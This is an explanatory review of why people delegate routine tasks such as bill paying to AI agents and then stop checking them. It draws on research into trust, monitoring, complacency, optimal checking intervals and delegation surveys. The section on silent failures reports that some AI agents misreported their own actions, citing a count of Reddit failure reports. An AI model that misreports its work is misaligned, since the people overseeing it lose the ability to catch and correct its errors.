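# Set-and-forget delegation: why people hand simple, predictable tasks to automated systems and stop checking them

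## What it means to set a task and forget it

Set-and-forget delegation means giving a recurring task to an automated system and then rarely or never checking on it. Bank standing orders, heating timers and mail filters are common household examples. AI agents, which plan and take actions with software tools on a user's behalf, have widened the range of tasks that people can delegate this way.

Suppose a household lets an AI assistant pay its bills. Someone hands over the task by connecting the assistant to the mailbox and the bank account and telling it to read the emailed invoices every Friday and pay whatever is due. For about a month, that person compares every invoice with the payment, down to the account number, and finds no mistakes. After that they only glance at the total on some Fridays, and by the summer they have stopped checking.

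Users do not always go through these four steps in order, but some describe a similar course. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first and later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a study of an agent that plans and carries out coordination work, ten participants grew more comfortable with delegating over successive sessions, and one began skimming because the agent flagged problems itself. People also return to earlier steps. Another interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* started verifying things again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist, though the interviews do not show how long such renewed care lasts.

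### Handing over

Delegation is giving a system the authority to carry out a task, such as paying the household's water bill, rather than only taking its advice, such as a reminder that the bill is due. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, make the same distinction, since a system given a whole task may plan and act as well as recommend. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use a stricter definition, in which responsibility and accountability are transferred along with authority. In a household that transfer is incomplete, because the people named on the bill still owe the late fee for a missed payment.

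An AI agent also takes over a good deal of discretion. A standing order moves a fixed sum on a fixed date, but an agent told to "pay what is due" decides whether a disputed invoice is due, unless somebody has told it to ask. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, regard this as unavoidable when people delegate through short instructions in ordinary language.

The assistant's reliability is the share of occasions on which it does the task correctly. If it pays 98 bills in 100 correctly, its reliability is 98 per cent. Its predictability is how well the user knows in advance what it will do and what a correct result looks like. If both errors in the hundred are on invoices in a foreign currency, the household soon learns which bills to check. An assistant that makes only one error in a hundred is more reliable, but if that error could be on any bill, the assistant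 is less predictable and takes more work to check.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the user's expectation that the system will do the task properly. Researchers measure this attitude by questionnaire. Reliance is a behavior. The user lets the system act, or accepts its result, without doing the task or checking it themselves.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a review of research from several disciplines, explain why the two need separate names. They treat trust as one step in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. The household believes that the assistant has made no mistakes so far, comes to trust it, intends to leave it alone, and does so. Other factors can intervene between any two steps. A husband who trusts the assistant completely may keep checking because his wife insists, and a wife who doubts it may let it run because she has no time to check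 on Fridays. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but are too busy to switch it on.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they actually depended on it. The correlation across people was, on average, quite low, so a trust score is weak evidence of how often somebody checks.

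Reliance alone also does not show whether the user was right to rely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a record of accepted advice does not show whether the person had good grounds for accepting it or merely happened to agree with it. A correct payment looks the same on the household's bank statement whether or not anyone checked it carefully.

Trust is appropriate when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also ask how closely trust follows differences within one system. The assistant may be nearly perfect on electricity bills but poor on tradesmen's invoices, and a household that trusts it equally on both is judging the whole system by a run of easy successes. Trust should also change over time, for instance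 after a software update.

Their review also roughly describes how trust develops. Studies of personal relationships suggest that trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on something like faith. A study of workers adapting to new technology found a similar progression, from trial and error through understanding to faith. The household's four steps may follow a similar pattern. By the last step, nobody is collecting new evidence about the assistant, so trust depends on evidence from the first month.

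### Watching, and what watching can miss

Monitoring means looking at a system's state or output to notice failures. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. The household goes from checking every payment to checking now and then, and might eventually rely on an alert that sounds only when a bill exceeds the usual amount. With such an alert, the household has handed over part of the monitoring along with the task, and it will learn about large errors but not small ones.

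Oversight is monitoring together with the knowledge and power to step in and correct. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer must be able to change what happens, know enough about the situation, have the self-control to act and want to reduce the risk. A monthly statement shows the household a wrong transfer only after the money has gone. If the assistant lists Friday's payments on Thursday and someone who knows the suppliers can strike one out, the household has oversight, but only as long as that person reads the list.

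Complacency is monitoring less than the situation warrants, so that failures slip through. How much checking is warranted depends on how often errors occur, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does, so not checking doesn't prove complacency. It may be exactly right for a fixed-price subscription of a few euros. Some of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they chose not to evaluate unimportant work. One admitted that when very busy they might not even notice skipping the evaluation, which is closer to complacency. Parasuraman and Riley used the older terms "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures, and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would be useful.

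A silent failure is an error that produces no alarm or other sign, so people find it only if they look. For example, the household cancels a gym membership, but the gym keeps sending invoices and the assistant keeps paying them. Every payment clears, so nothing alerts the household. If the assistant had failed to pay the electricity company, a reminder would have come within weeks. Agents can make matters worse by misreporting their own work. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 descriptions of failures in delegated work from Reddit posts, and in 679 of them, about a tenth, the agent had misreported its actions. People do not post about misreports they never noticed, so that share is a poor measure of how common they are.

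The same researchers asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of failure by how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across 23 kinds, the failures rated more serious tended to be rated harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). The users were judging written scenarios, many of which they had never experienced, and a failure may seem more serious because it seems hard to notice.

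### Simple, predictable and low-stakes tasks

When people say they hand over "simple" tasks, they often mean that the tasks are also predictable and low-stakes. A simple task has few steps and choices. A predictable task has a result that the user can predict well enough to recognise a wrong one. A low-stakes task does little harm when it goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues likewise list complexity, uncertainty and criticality as separate characteristics of a task.

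Paying the rent on the first of the month is simple and predictable, but a household that misses it twice may be in serious trouble. A tax return for an employee with one job takes many steps, but the result should be close to last year's, so a large error stands out. Picking a film for Saturday night is simple and harmless, but nobody can say beforehand what the right choice is. Household bills are a mixture, ranging from the fixed broadband charge to the plumber's invoice.

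Simplicity gives some reason to expect that the system will get the task right. Predictability makes a check quick, because the checker knows what to expect. Only low stakes make an undetected error bearable, and the stakes of a recurring task can be higher than they look. An overcharge of four euros a week comes to 208 euros in a year, though no single payment looks worth a complaint. Tomašev and colleagues add verifiability, or how much effort it takes to validate a result, and reversibility, the degree to which one can undo it. Deleting an unsent e-mail is easier than recovering money from a stranger's account.

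### From doing to supervising

Once the assistant pays the bills, the household's job changes from paying to supervising. The classic account of that change is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, then leave him whatever they could not think how to automate. His job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

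Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong, yet the operator now gets less practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few actions and no overshoot. After a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may make the process oscillate, and cannot easily tell whether the fault is in the plant or in their own control of it. Their knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They also lack a sense of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get this.

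Monitoring is no easier, since experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody must notice when the alarm breaks down, and operators monitor equipment poorly after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. It is also odd to ask an operator to judge whether the automatic controller is doing its job well, when the plant has the controller because it does that job better than the operator. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on training.

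In the household, paying routine invoices gave someone the practice needed to handle unusual ones. After a year of automated payments, a message arrives saying that the plumber has changed banks, and a person has to decide whether it is genuine or fraudulent. Whoever used to pay the bills would have known the plumber's old account number, his usual charge and perhaps his way of writing, but nobody knows these things now.

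Bainbridge also saw that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that people don't notice the trend until it is beyond control. An assistant that tops up the current account from savings whenever the balance runs low would hide a shortfall this way, because the bills would still go out on time while the savings drained away. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

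It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond plants and cockpits. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* with office work in mind, and observed that research in the field typically concerns tasks of perception and movement, often in emergencies. They still expect office workers to lose their knowledge of a process once it is successfully automated. Bainbridge wrote that a system can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the hard problems arise in processes that must keep going, such as flying an aircraft. A household can switch the assistant off and pay by hand next week. Paying bills takes little dexterity, and speed hardly matters, but the household does become less familiar with its own bills, so the part of her argument that applies best here is the loss of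 knowledge.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI agents wears down the critical judgement needed to oversee them. Their position paper relies partly on users' own reports and on what they call initial evidence, so for agents this is more a serious hypothesis than a measured effect.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

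The household's story raises two questions. The first is why people hand such tasks over at all, and which features of the task, the system or the person influence that decision. The second is how their checking changes afterwards, including how fast it declines, whether it declines further than it should, and what restores it. Reliability affects both the decision and the checking, because people have more reason to use an assistant that makes fewer mistakes, but they also get less practice at catching them.

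No single kind of study answers both questions. Theory can show when it would make sense for someone who knew the error rate and the costs to stop checking, but not what people actually do. Surveys and interviews can show which tasks people say they would hand over and how they explain their choices. These answers describe intended delegation, which *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) distinguishes from enacted delegation, the division of work that can be observed during the activity. Such studies are also limited by what people remember. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure unprompted, although each of the 23 kinds of failure was familiar to some of them once they read an example.

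Experiments on choosing between automation and doing the task oneself can isolate a cause because the researcher changes one thing at a time, though they are usually short and the stakes small. In experiments on monitoring, including those in which people check an AI agent's work, researchers can count missed failures exactly because they planted the failures themselves. Usage records can show what many people do over months, such as how often they interrupt an agent, but not whether anyone was reading the screen. Field studies can follow people with their own money, heating and cars, where many other things change too. Accident reports can trace in detail how a failure continued while nobody was looking, but they cover only cases that ended badly, so they can't be used to work out how often the same inattention did no harm.

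## Theory: when handing over a task and rarely checking it makes sense

A person who knew how often the bill-paying assistant makes errors, how much harm an undiscovered error does and how much effort a check takes could calculate how often to check. No real household knows all of this, but the calculation is still useful because without some such standard it is hard to tell whether a person who has almost stopped checking is being careless or sensible.

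### The best interval between checks

Some failures continue until somebody finds them, like the payments to the gym after the household had cancelled its membership. Suppose such failures start at a rate of λ per week, each costs L per week while it lasts, and somebody checks every T weeks. Each check costs c, which is mostly the value of the time it takes.

The checks then cost c/T per week. A failure can start at any moment between two checks, so on average it runs for half the interval before the next check reveals it. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook, contains the same result for periodic checks, on the assumption that the probability of failure builds up evenly over time. By then the failure has cost LT/2, and since λ failures start per week, the average loss is λLT/2 per week. Together:

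weekly cost = c/T + λLT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/λL)

At that interval the household spends as much on checks as it loses to failures, and the two together come to √(2cλL) per week.

Suppose a check costs €1 of somebody's time, a failure starts about once in a hundred weeks (λ = 0.01), and each failure costs €40 a week until someone finds it. The best interval between checks is then about 2.2 weeks, at a total cost of 89 cents a week. If the assistant becomes ten times more reliable, so that a failure starts once in a thousand weeks, the best interval rises to about 7.1 weeks and the cost falls to 28 cents a week. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so ten times fewer failures justify only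 about three times fewer checks. A hundredfold improvement would lengthen the interval to 22 weeks. The best interval remains finite as long as failures can start and persist and the task goes on indefinitely.

| Check every | Weekly cost, one failure per 100 weeks | Weekly cost, one failure per 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | €1.20 | €1.02 |
| 2 weeks | €0.90 | €0.54 |
| 4 weeks | €1.05 | €0.33 |
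| 7 weeks | €1.54 | €0.28 |
| 26 weeks | €5.24 | €0.56 |

Small departures from the best interval add little to the cost. Checking twice as often as is best, or half as often, raises it by a quarter. With the less reliable assistant, a household that checks only twice a year raises its cost to almost six times the minimum. With the more reliable one, checking twice a year costs about half as much as checking weekly.

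Checking also feels more pointless with the better assistant. At the best interval, about one check in 45 finds a problem with the first assistant, and about one in 141 with the second. When the second assistant does fail, the failure lasts three and a half weeks on average and costs about €141, compared with €45 for the first. Anyone who judged the two households by a single bad episode would therefore wrongly blame the one with the better assistant.

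The formula also helps decide whether to hand the task over at all. Suppose that paying by hand takes €2 of time a week and never goes wrong. An assistant that starts a persistent failure every 20 weeks needs a check every week, which brings its cost to exactly €2 a week as well. A more reliable assistant is worth using, leaving aside the effort of setting it up.

### What the formula assumes

The result is an approximation that holds when the chance of a failure starting between checks is small. In the example, that chance is about 2 per cent. For a constant failure rate, the exact best interval solves e^(λT) − λT − 1 = λc/L, which gives 2.23 weeks instead of 2.24.

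The assumption that failures persist matters much more. Suppose instead that every error is a one-off, such as a single invoice paid twice, and that the money can be recovered if someone spots it. Checking a payment is then worthwhile only if the probability of an error times the recoverable sum exceeds the cost of the check. If each payment has a 5 per cent chance of losing €40, a €1 check is worth making on every payment, but at 2 per cent it is worth making on none. A modest gain in reliability can therefore justify going from checking every payment to checking none. The gradual decline in checking towards a low but positive level applies to failures that continue until somebody looks.

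Some persistent failures eventually show symptoms. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models a system whose symptoms appear some time after it fails, so either an inspection or the symptoms may reveal the failure. In the simple model, when the delay is fixed and the loss ends once the symptom appears, checking is worthwhile only if the delay is longer than the best interval between checks. For example, if an unpaid electricity bill brings a reminder after three weeks, it is worth checking for with the first assistant, whose best interval is 2.2 weeks, but not with the second. Checking is also unnecessary for a task that lasts less than about 1.4 times the best interval, if the losses stop when the task ends.

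The formula also assumes that a check always finds the failure. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) drops this assumption and gives exact schedules for tests that take time and can miss failures. In the bill-paying case, if each check has only an even chance of catching an existing failure, the best interval shrinks from 2.2 weeks to 1.3 and the weekly cost rises to €1.55. A quick glance that took a quarter of the time would still cost less, at €0.77 a week. But this calculation assumes that each glance is a new chance to notice the failure, and a person who reads only the totals will miss a changed account number every time.

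Reliability engineers have studied such schedules for decades. Nakagawa (1980) cites Barlow and Proschan's summary of schedules that minimise the expected cost up to the detection of a failure. In the general problem, the failure rate may change with age, and a system that becomes more likely to fail as it ages needs checks at shrinking intervals. Keller, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974), made the problem tractable by treating checks as a continuous density, the number per unit of time. When losses grow in proportion to time, the best density at any moment is √(λL/2c), where λ is the failure rate at that moment. If a software update makes failures 25 times more likely for a month, the household should check five times as often during that month. Keller also gave a minimax solution, which limits the worst case, for someone who does not know the probability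 of failure.

Nakagawa's own problem was a standby generator. A broken generator does no harm until the power fails, so he asked how often to test it to keep the chance that it is already broken below a fixed limit. An automatic backup of family photographs is similar. If backups silently break once in a hundred weeks, a test every five weeks keeps the chance of a broken backup under 5 per cent. If they break once in a thousand weeks, a test every 51 weeks is enough. Here a tenfold gain in reliability does justify about a tenth as many checks.

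More recent models describe machines that wear out. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) models inspections at uneven intervals. Its numerical example weighs a cost of 40 monetary units per inspection against 80 per unit of downtime, and includes the costs of replacement before and after failure. An inspector can see wear before a machine breaks down, but a household usually gets no such warning before a payment goes to the wrong account.

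### What a clean record proves

The household doesn't know λ, but it has a record of, say, 50 payments, all correct. If the assistant gets each payment wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 50 correct payments in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.058. So the record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of payments.

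This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Someone who first considered every failure rate equally likely would now put the chance of an error on the next payment at 1 in 52. But even an assistant that gets 2 payments in 100 wrong has a 36 per cent chance of making no mistake in 50. The household in the example stopped comparing every invoice after about a month. If it had seen twelve correct payments by then, an error rate of up to 22 per cent was still possible. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

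The same reasoning applies to persistent failures, with weeks in place of payments. After n clean weeks, a cautious household should allow for up to 3/n failures a week. If a check costs €1 and a failure loses €40 a week, the best interval between checks is √(n/60) weeks. After 50 clean weeks, this interval is just under one week, so the cautious household would still check every Friday. A household that used the estimate of one failure in 52 weeks would check about every eleven days. The cautious household would need 3,000 clean weeks, nearly 58 years, to justify the seven-week interval.

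Nobody can gather that much evidence alone, so people who check a new system every other month are relying on something besides their own experience. They may have good reason to, since 3,000 households that use the same assistant for a week produce 3,000 household-weeks of evidence, if somebody collects it. However, that evidence would not include faults that appear only in the second year of use.

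The inference also fails in ways that more runs would not fix, because the record covers only what somebody checked. If the household's checks catch half of all errors, 50 apparently clean payments are compatible with an error rate of about 12 per cent. Those payments provide no evidence about kinds of error that the checks never cover. By September, a household that checked closely for four weeks and then stopped has only four weeks of evidence about silent failures, even if it remembers six months without trouble.

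The calculation also requires that future payments resemble past ones. After a software update, a change of bank or a change in a supplier's invoice layout, the assistant's past record may no longer predict how well it will perform. Fraud is a worse problem because forgers can study which invoices assistants accept and copy them.

Finally, a count of failures leaves out their size. Suppose that in any week there is one chance in a thousand that the assistant sends €20,000 to a fraudster. The average loss is €20 a week, many times the cost of its ordinary errors, yet 95 households in 100 would see no such loss in the first 50 weeks. Periodic checks would not help the other five much, because the money would be gone before anybody looked. A cap on payments or an approval step for large sums would help. For a family that could not survive the loss, the average understates the risk.

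### When seldom looking counts as complacency

Missing a failure does not prove that someone watching automation was complacent, although psychologists who study such monitoring have often inferred complacency this way. Moray and Inagaki made this objection in 2000, and Bagheri and Jamieson started from it in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004). Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even if they divide their attention in the best possible way, some failures will come and go while they are looking elsewhere. Complacency means looking less often than one should, so to show it, a researcher has to compare how often people looked with how often it would have been best to look.

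Suppose a warning stays on a display for ten seconds, and the best division of attention allows one brief look every fifteen. A person who follows this schedule perfectly still misses a third of the warnings. An experimenter who saw only the score might well blame the person for those misses.

Moray later called monitoring complacent when it falls below the optimum, "eutectic" when it meets it, and sceptical when it exceeds it. The same behaviour can fit any of these labels, depending on how often failures start. A household that checks every seven weeks is complacent if failures start once in a hundred weeks and eutectic if they start once in a thousand.

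The argument is right about what a missed failure proves, but it makes complacency hard to establish outside a laboratory. The optimum depends on the cost of a check, and only the person checking knows what their time is worth. If a check costs €10 instead of €1, because Friday evening is the only free evening of the week, the best interval for the less reliable assistant is also seven weeks. Someone with enough freedom to choose the costs can defend almost any amount of neglect. Researchers can apply the test only where they have fixed the costs in advance.

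### A benchmark for one laboratory task

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing optimum in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004). They used a simplified flight simulation with three equally important tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a target area, kept the fuel in two tanks within set limits, and watched four engine gauges. An automatic system normally reset any gauge that showed an abnormal value. When it failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct the malfunction.

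In the model, each look lasts one second, so a person has at most one look per second to divide among the three displays. Each task has a penalty that ranges from 1, if the person never looks at its display, to 0, if they look at nothing else. The penalty is the share of automation failures missed for the gauges, the share of time outside the target area for the joystick, and the share of time outside the limits for the fuel. To measure how quickly each penalty falls as people look more often, the researchers had people look at one display at a time to the beat of a metronome and recorded their performance. They then computed the division of looks with the lowest total penalty.

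In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best plan was to look at the joystick task every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The plan was practically the same whether the automation corrected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions or only 56.25 per cent, whereas the checking formula gives fewer checks as reliability rises. The results differ because the model penalises the share of uncorrected malfunctions that the person misses, not the number. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which the more reliable system left two for the person and the less reliable one left seven. Missing one of two carries the same penalty as missing three and a half of seven, so the failure rate drops out of the calculation. A penalty for each missed failure would have led to fewer looks at the more reliable system, and it is the natural choice for bills, where every error costs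 money.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the benchmark to eye movements from their earlier experiment, in which 24 people worked on the simulation for two hours each, six in each reliability condition. People whose automation was constantly reliable looked at the gauges significantly less often than the others, and their overall division of attention was the worst by the benchmark. Their monitoring deteriorated over the first three ten-minute blocks, then improved, and by the eighth block it resembled that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this pattern was evidence against complacency, which should grow with long exposure to reliable automation.

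The data do not fully support that conclusion. By Moray and Inagaki's own definition, people who looked too seldom during the first hour were complacent during that hour, even if they recovered, and they still detected fewer failures than the other groups after their looking had improved. However, distance from the optimum was not unique to reliable automation. Two of the other groups also fell significantly short of it overall, partly because everybody tended to look too little at the joystick task and too much at the fuel. No person could reach the optimum, since it assumed that people never looked away from the screen to use the keyboard. The recovery also happened within two hours, in an experiment where participants knew that the system would sometimes fail, so it is little evidence of how people monitor automatic payments in the seventh month.

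At the model's recommended rate of looking, people would have caught almost all malfunctions without any automation, so Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that the task needed to be automated. If a person has to look as often as before, handing over the task saves only the work of correcting malfunctions, which was a small part of the effort in this simulation.

### Attention, first impressions and trust

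Psychological accounts describe why actual people check less, and they differ over what drives the decline.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People neglect the automated task because it can continue without them. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, each time someone neglects the automation and nothing bad follows, that person becomes readier to neglect it again. They also distinguished paying attention to something from looking at it, because in one experiment people missed failures even when the automated display lay directly on top of the task they were working on. A record of eye movements, such as Bagheri and Jamieson used, may therefore count a look in which the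 person took nothing in.

Under this explanation, people are especially likely to neglect a simple, steady task because it never requires their attention. Checking should decline fastest in busy households and recover when life becomes quieter, even if the assistant has not changed. Some people will glance at the task every Friday for years and still not notice a wrong account number.

The psychologist Ellen Langer described a different mechanism, "premature cognitive commitment". People who first meet something with no reason to think critically about it form a fixed view, and later apply that view without reconsidering it. In an experiment that Chanowitz and Langer published in 1981, people read about an invented perceptual disorder. The researchers led some of them to regard it as irrelevant to themselves, while others had a reason to think about it. Once participants believed they had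 the disorder, the first group did worse on tests than the second. Automation researchers borrowed the idea to explain why people might watch a system less closely when its reliability is constant than when it varies.

If Langer's mechanism is at work in the household, the first month matters more than all the later ones. An assistant that pays every bill correctly in April becomes "the thing that pays the bills", and nobody reconsiders whether to check it in October, when it has gained access to a second account. Steadiness is then a hazard in itself, separate from reliability, because an early mistake or some visible variation would keep people thinking. The checking formula ignores the order of events, since a failure in the first week and one in the fortieth are equally good evidence about a constant failure rate.

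Lee and See give trust the main role in their explanation. Some researchers treat trust as a calculation of costs and benefits, much like the one above. Lee and See consider this approach useful for working out how much trust is warranted, but too demanding to describe how people actually behave. In their account, people also judge by category and reputation, and trust is ultimately a feeling that guides behaviour when people lack the time or knowledge to calculate. It replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

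People can base their trust in an automated system on how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers made it for. A new user has no record of its performance but may have read a clear description of its purpose. Trust can therefore begin as something close to faith and gain evidence later, whereas between people the evidence usually comes first. This would explain how a household comes to rely on an assistant long before its record could justify doing so.

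Trust and reliance form a loop. People who use the assistant see it succeed, trust it more and watch it less, while people who distrust it don't use it and so never see it do well. According to Lee and See, trust may keep growing even if faults occasionally occur. Small initial differences can therefore grow until one person relies on the automation completely and another does everything by hand. In Lee and Moray's experiments, trust fell after a fault and recovered only gradually, so trust may lag behind the system's real condition, whether the system is getting better or worse.

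Several of the studies that Lee and See reviewed found that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and that people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A household may therefore keep trusting an assistant that always pays the plumber a day late but lose trust in one that is occasionally a few cents out, even though the late payments could easily be more expensive under the cost formula. For simple, steady tasks, this account implies that trust builds quickly and people check less as it grows. They may well end up checking less than is optimal, because less checking also gives them less evidence that could correct their trust.

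In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, people who trusted the automation more tended to leave longer gaps between looks at the gauges (a moderate correlation of 0.34) and to detect fewer failures (−0.39). Average trust did not differ significantly between the reliability conditions, but each had only six people, so the study could easily have missed a difference. People with the constantly reliable system were the least confident in their ability to monitor it. The researchers suggested that these people suspected they were missing something and may have begun to look more often for that reason.

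A household that checks less every month fits all of these accounts, so the decline alone doesn't show which is right. The response to an announced software update is more informative. A person who follows the formula would check more at once, before anything has gone wrong. Someone whose view of the assistant was set in the first month would carry on as before. Someone whose trust rests on past performance would lose trust only after errors came to light, which could take a long time with few checks. A change in stakes also helps distinguish the accounts. If the bills quadruple, and the loss from a failure with them, the best interval between checks halves, so a person who follows the formula would check twice as often. A crowded week or a settled habit would give no reason for that increase.

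## Surveys and interviews: which tasks people say they would hand over

The checking formula includes only time, errors and money. When people say which tasks they would give to an AI system, their answers also depend on whether they would miss doing the task and whether they have already used AI for it.

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each participant rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the participant would want an AI system to do if it were able to do all of it. Answers ran from 0 ("none") through 2 ("a moderate amount") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Participants also said what they would pay for the service.

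| Area of life | One of its five scenarios | Average amount wanted (0 to 4) | Median one-off price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 | $10 |
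| Workplace | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication doses | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | Drafting stories and articles | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 | $5 |

In 15.0 per cent of the ratings, people wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16.0 per cent they wanted it to do none of it. Opinions varied widely around the averages. In personal finance, 17.0 per cent wanted complete automation and 18.7 per cent wanted none. For travel, about twice as many people chose complete automation (21.1 per cent) as chose none (10.4 per cent).

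People would not pay the most for the tasks they most wanted to hand over. Travel came first in the ratings, but the median price people would pay for it was $5, the same as for mental health, and about three in ten of all the one-off prices were zero. People may expect an app to plan a trip for free. Saying yes is also easy in a survey, where respondents don't have to pay and nothing can go wrong.

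### Trust, savings and tedium

The researchers used a statistical model to see what set the more wanted tasks apart, accounting for the area of life and each person's background. Trust in the AI agent had the strongest relationship with the answers. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, people wanted 0.47 points more automation. They also wanted 0.20 more for each point of preference for the AI to take the lead when working with a person, and 0.07 more for each point of expected savings. People who had already used AI for the same task rated it 0.16 higher than people who had not. Those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted 0.08 less automation for each point of worry.

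Privacy concerns made no detectable difference in this model. People worried about privacy equally in personal finance and mental health (3.32 out of 5 for both), but they were much more willing to hand over financial tasks. General attitude to AI made no detectable difference either, although a favourable attitude may show up as higher trust instead.

These figures are all correlations between answers each person gave in a single sitting. People who want to stop booking flights themselves may persuade themselves to trust the agent, and people who have used AI for translation may have done so because they were already willing. The survey therefore doesn't show that a month of good results would make people delegate more. It also provides little evidence about reliability, because respondents had to imagine a system that could do the whole task and weren't told how often it would fail. The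 sample leaned towards enthusiasts, with 62 per cent holding a positive view of AI and 88 per cent calling themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

People who wanted the AI to do a lot or all of a task could choose their reasons from a list that included freeing up time, avoiding repetitive or tedious work, reducing stress and staying organised in busy periods. Wheeler and colleagues do not report how many people chose each reason, so we can't tell from their survey whether tedium drives delegation.

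Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) counted such reasons for paid work in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, covering 844 tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they knew. Before giving a rating, they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether automation might threaten their job.

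Freeing up time for more valuable work was a reason in 69.4 per cent of the answers that favoured at least moderate automation. The repetitiveness of the task and the chance of better quality each came up in 46.6 per cent, and stress in 25.5 per cent. Wanting time for other work overlaps with finding a task repetitive, since people would gladly swap a dull task for another.

The average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, but for only 17.1 per cent of those in the arts, design and media. Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). The result for enjoyment fits the worry about fulfilment among Wheeler and colleagues' respondents. Enjoyment is unlikely to make a household keep handling its own gas bill, but it may well make one want to go on choosing its own holidays.

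### How many people ask to keep control

Wheeler and colleagues interpret their results as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work while a person keeps the final say over important decisions. One respondent, for example, wanted an agent to find a free appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers as a whole support this interpretation less than the quotation suggests.

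Everyone who wanted at least a little automation described how the AI should do the task. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by what people asked for, and an answer could fit several categories. In 48.0 per cent of answers, people asked the AI to carry out the task or deliver a finished product, and in 66.2 per cent they asked for help, suggestions or company in the work. In only 8.8 per cent, they explicitly asked to review, approve, choose or overrule, and in 3.3 per cent they asked for sources, reasons or confirmation that the AI had done what it was told.

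Of the answers, 25.6 per cent combined help with independent action, and Wheeler and colleagues cite this overlap as evidence for bounded autonomy. But asking for help is different from asking to supervise. Their example of a request for help is "Help me check things and remind me", where the AI does the checking and reminds a person who might forget.

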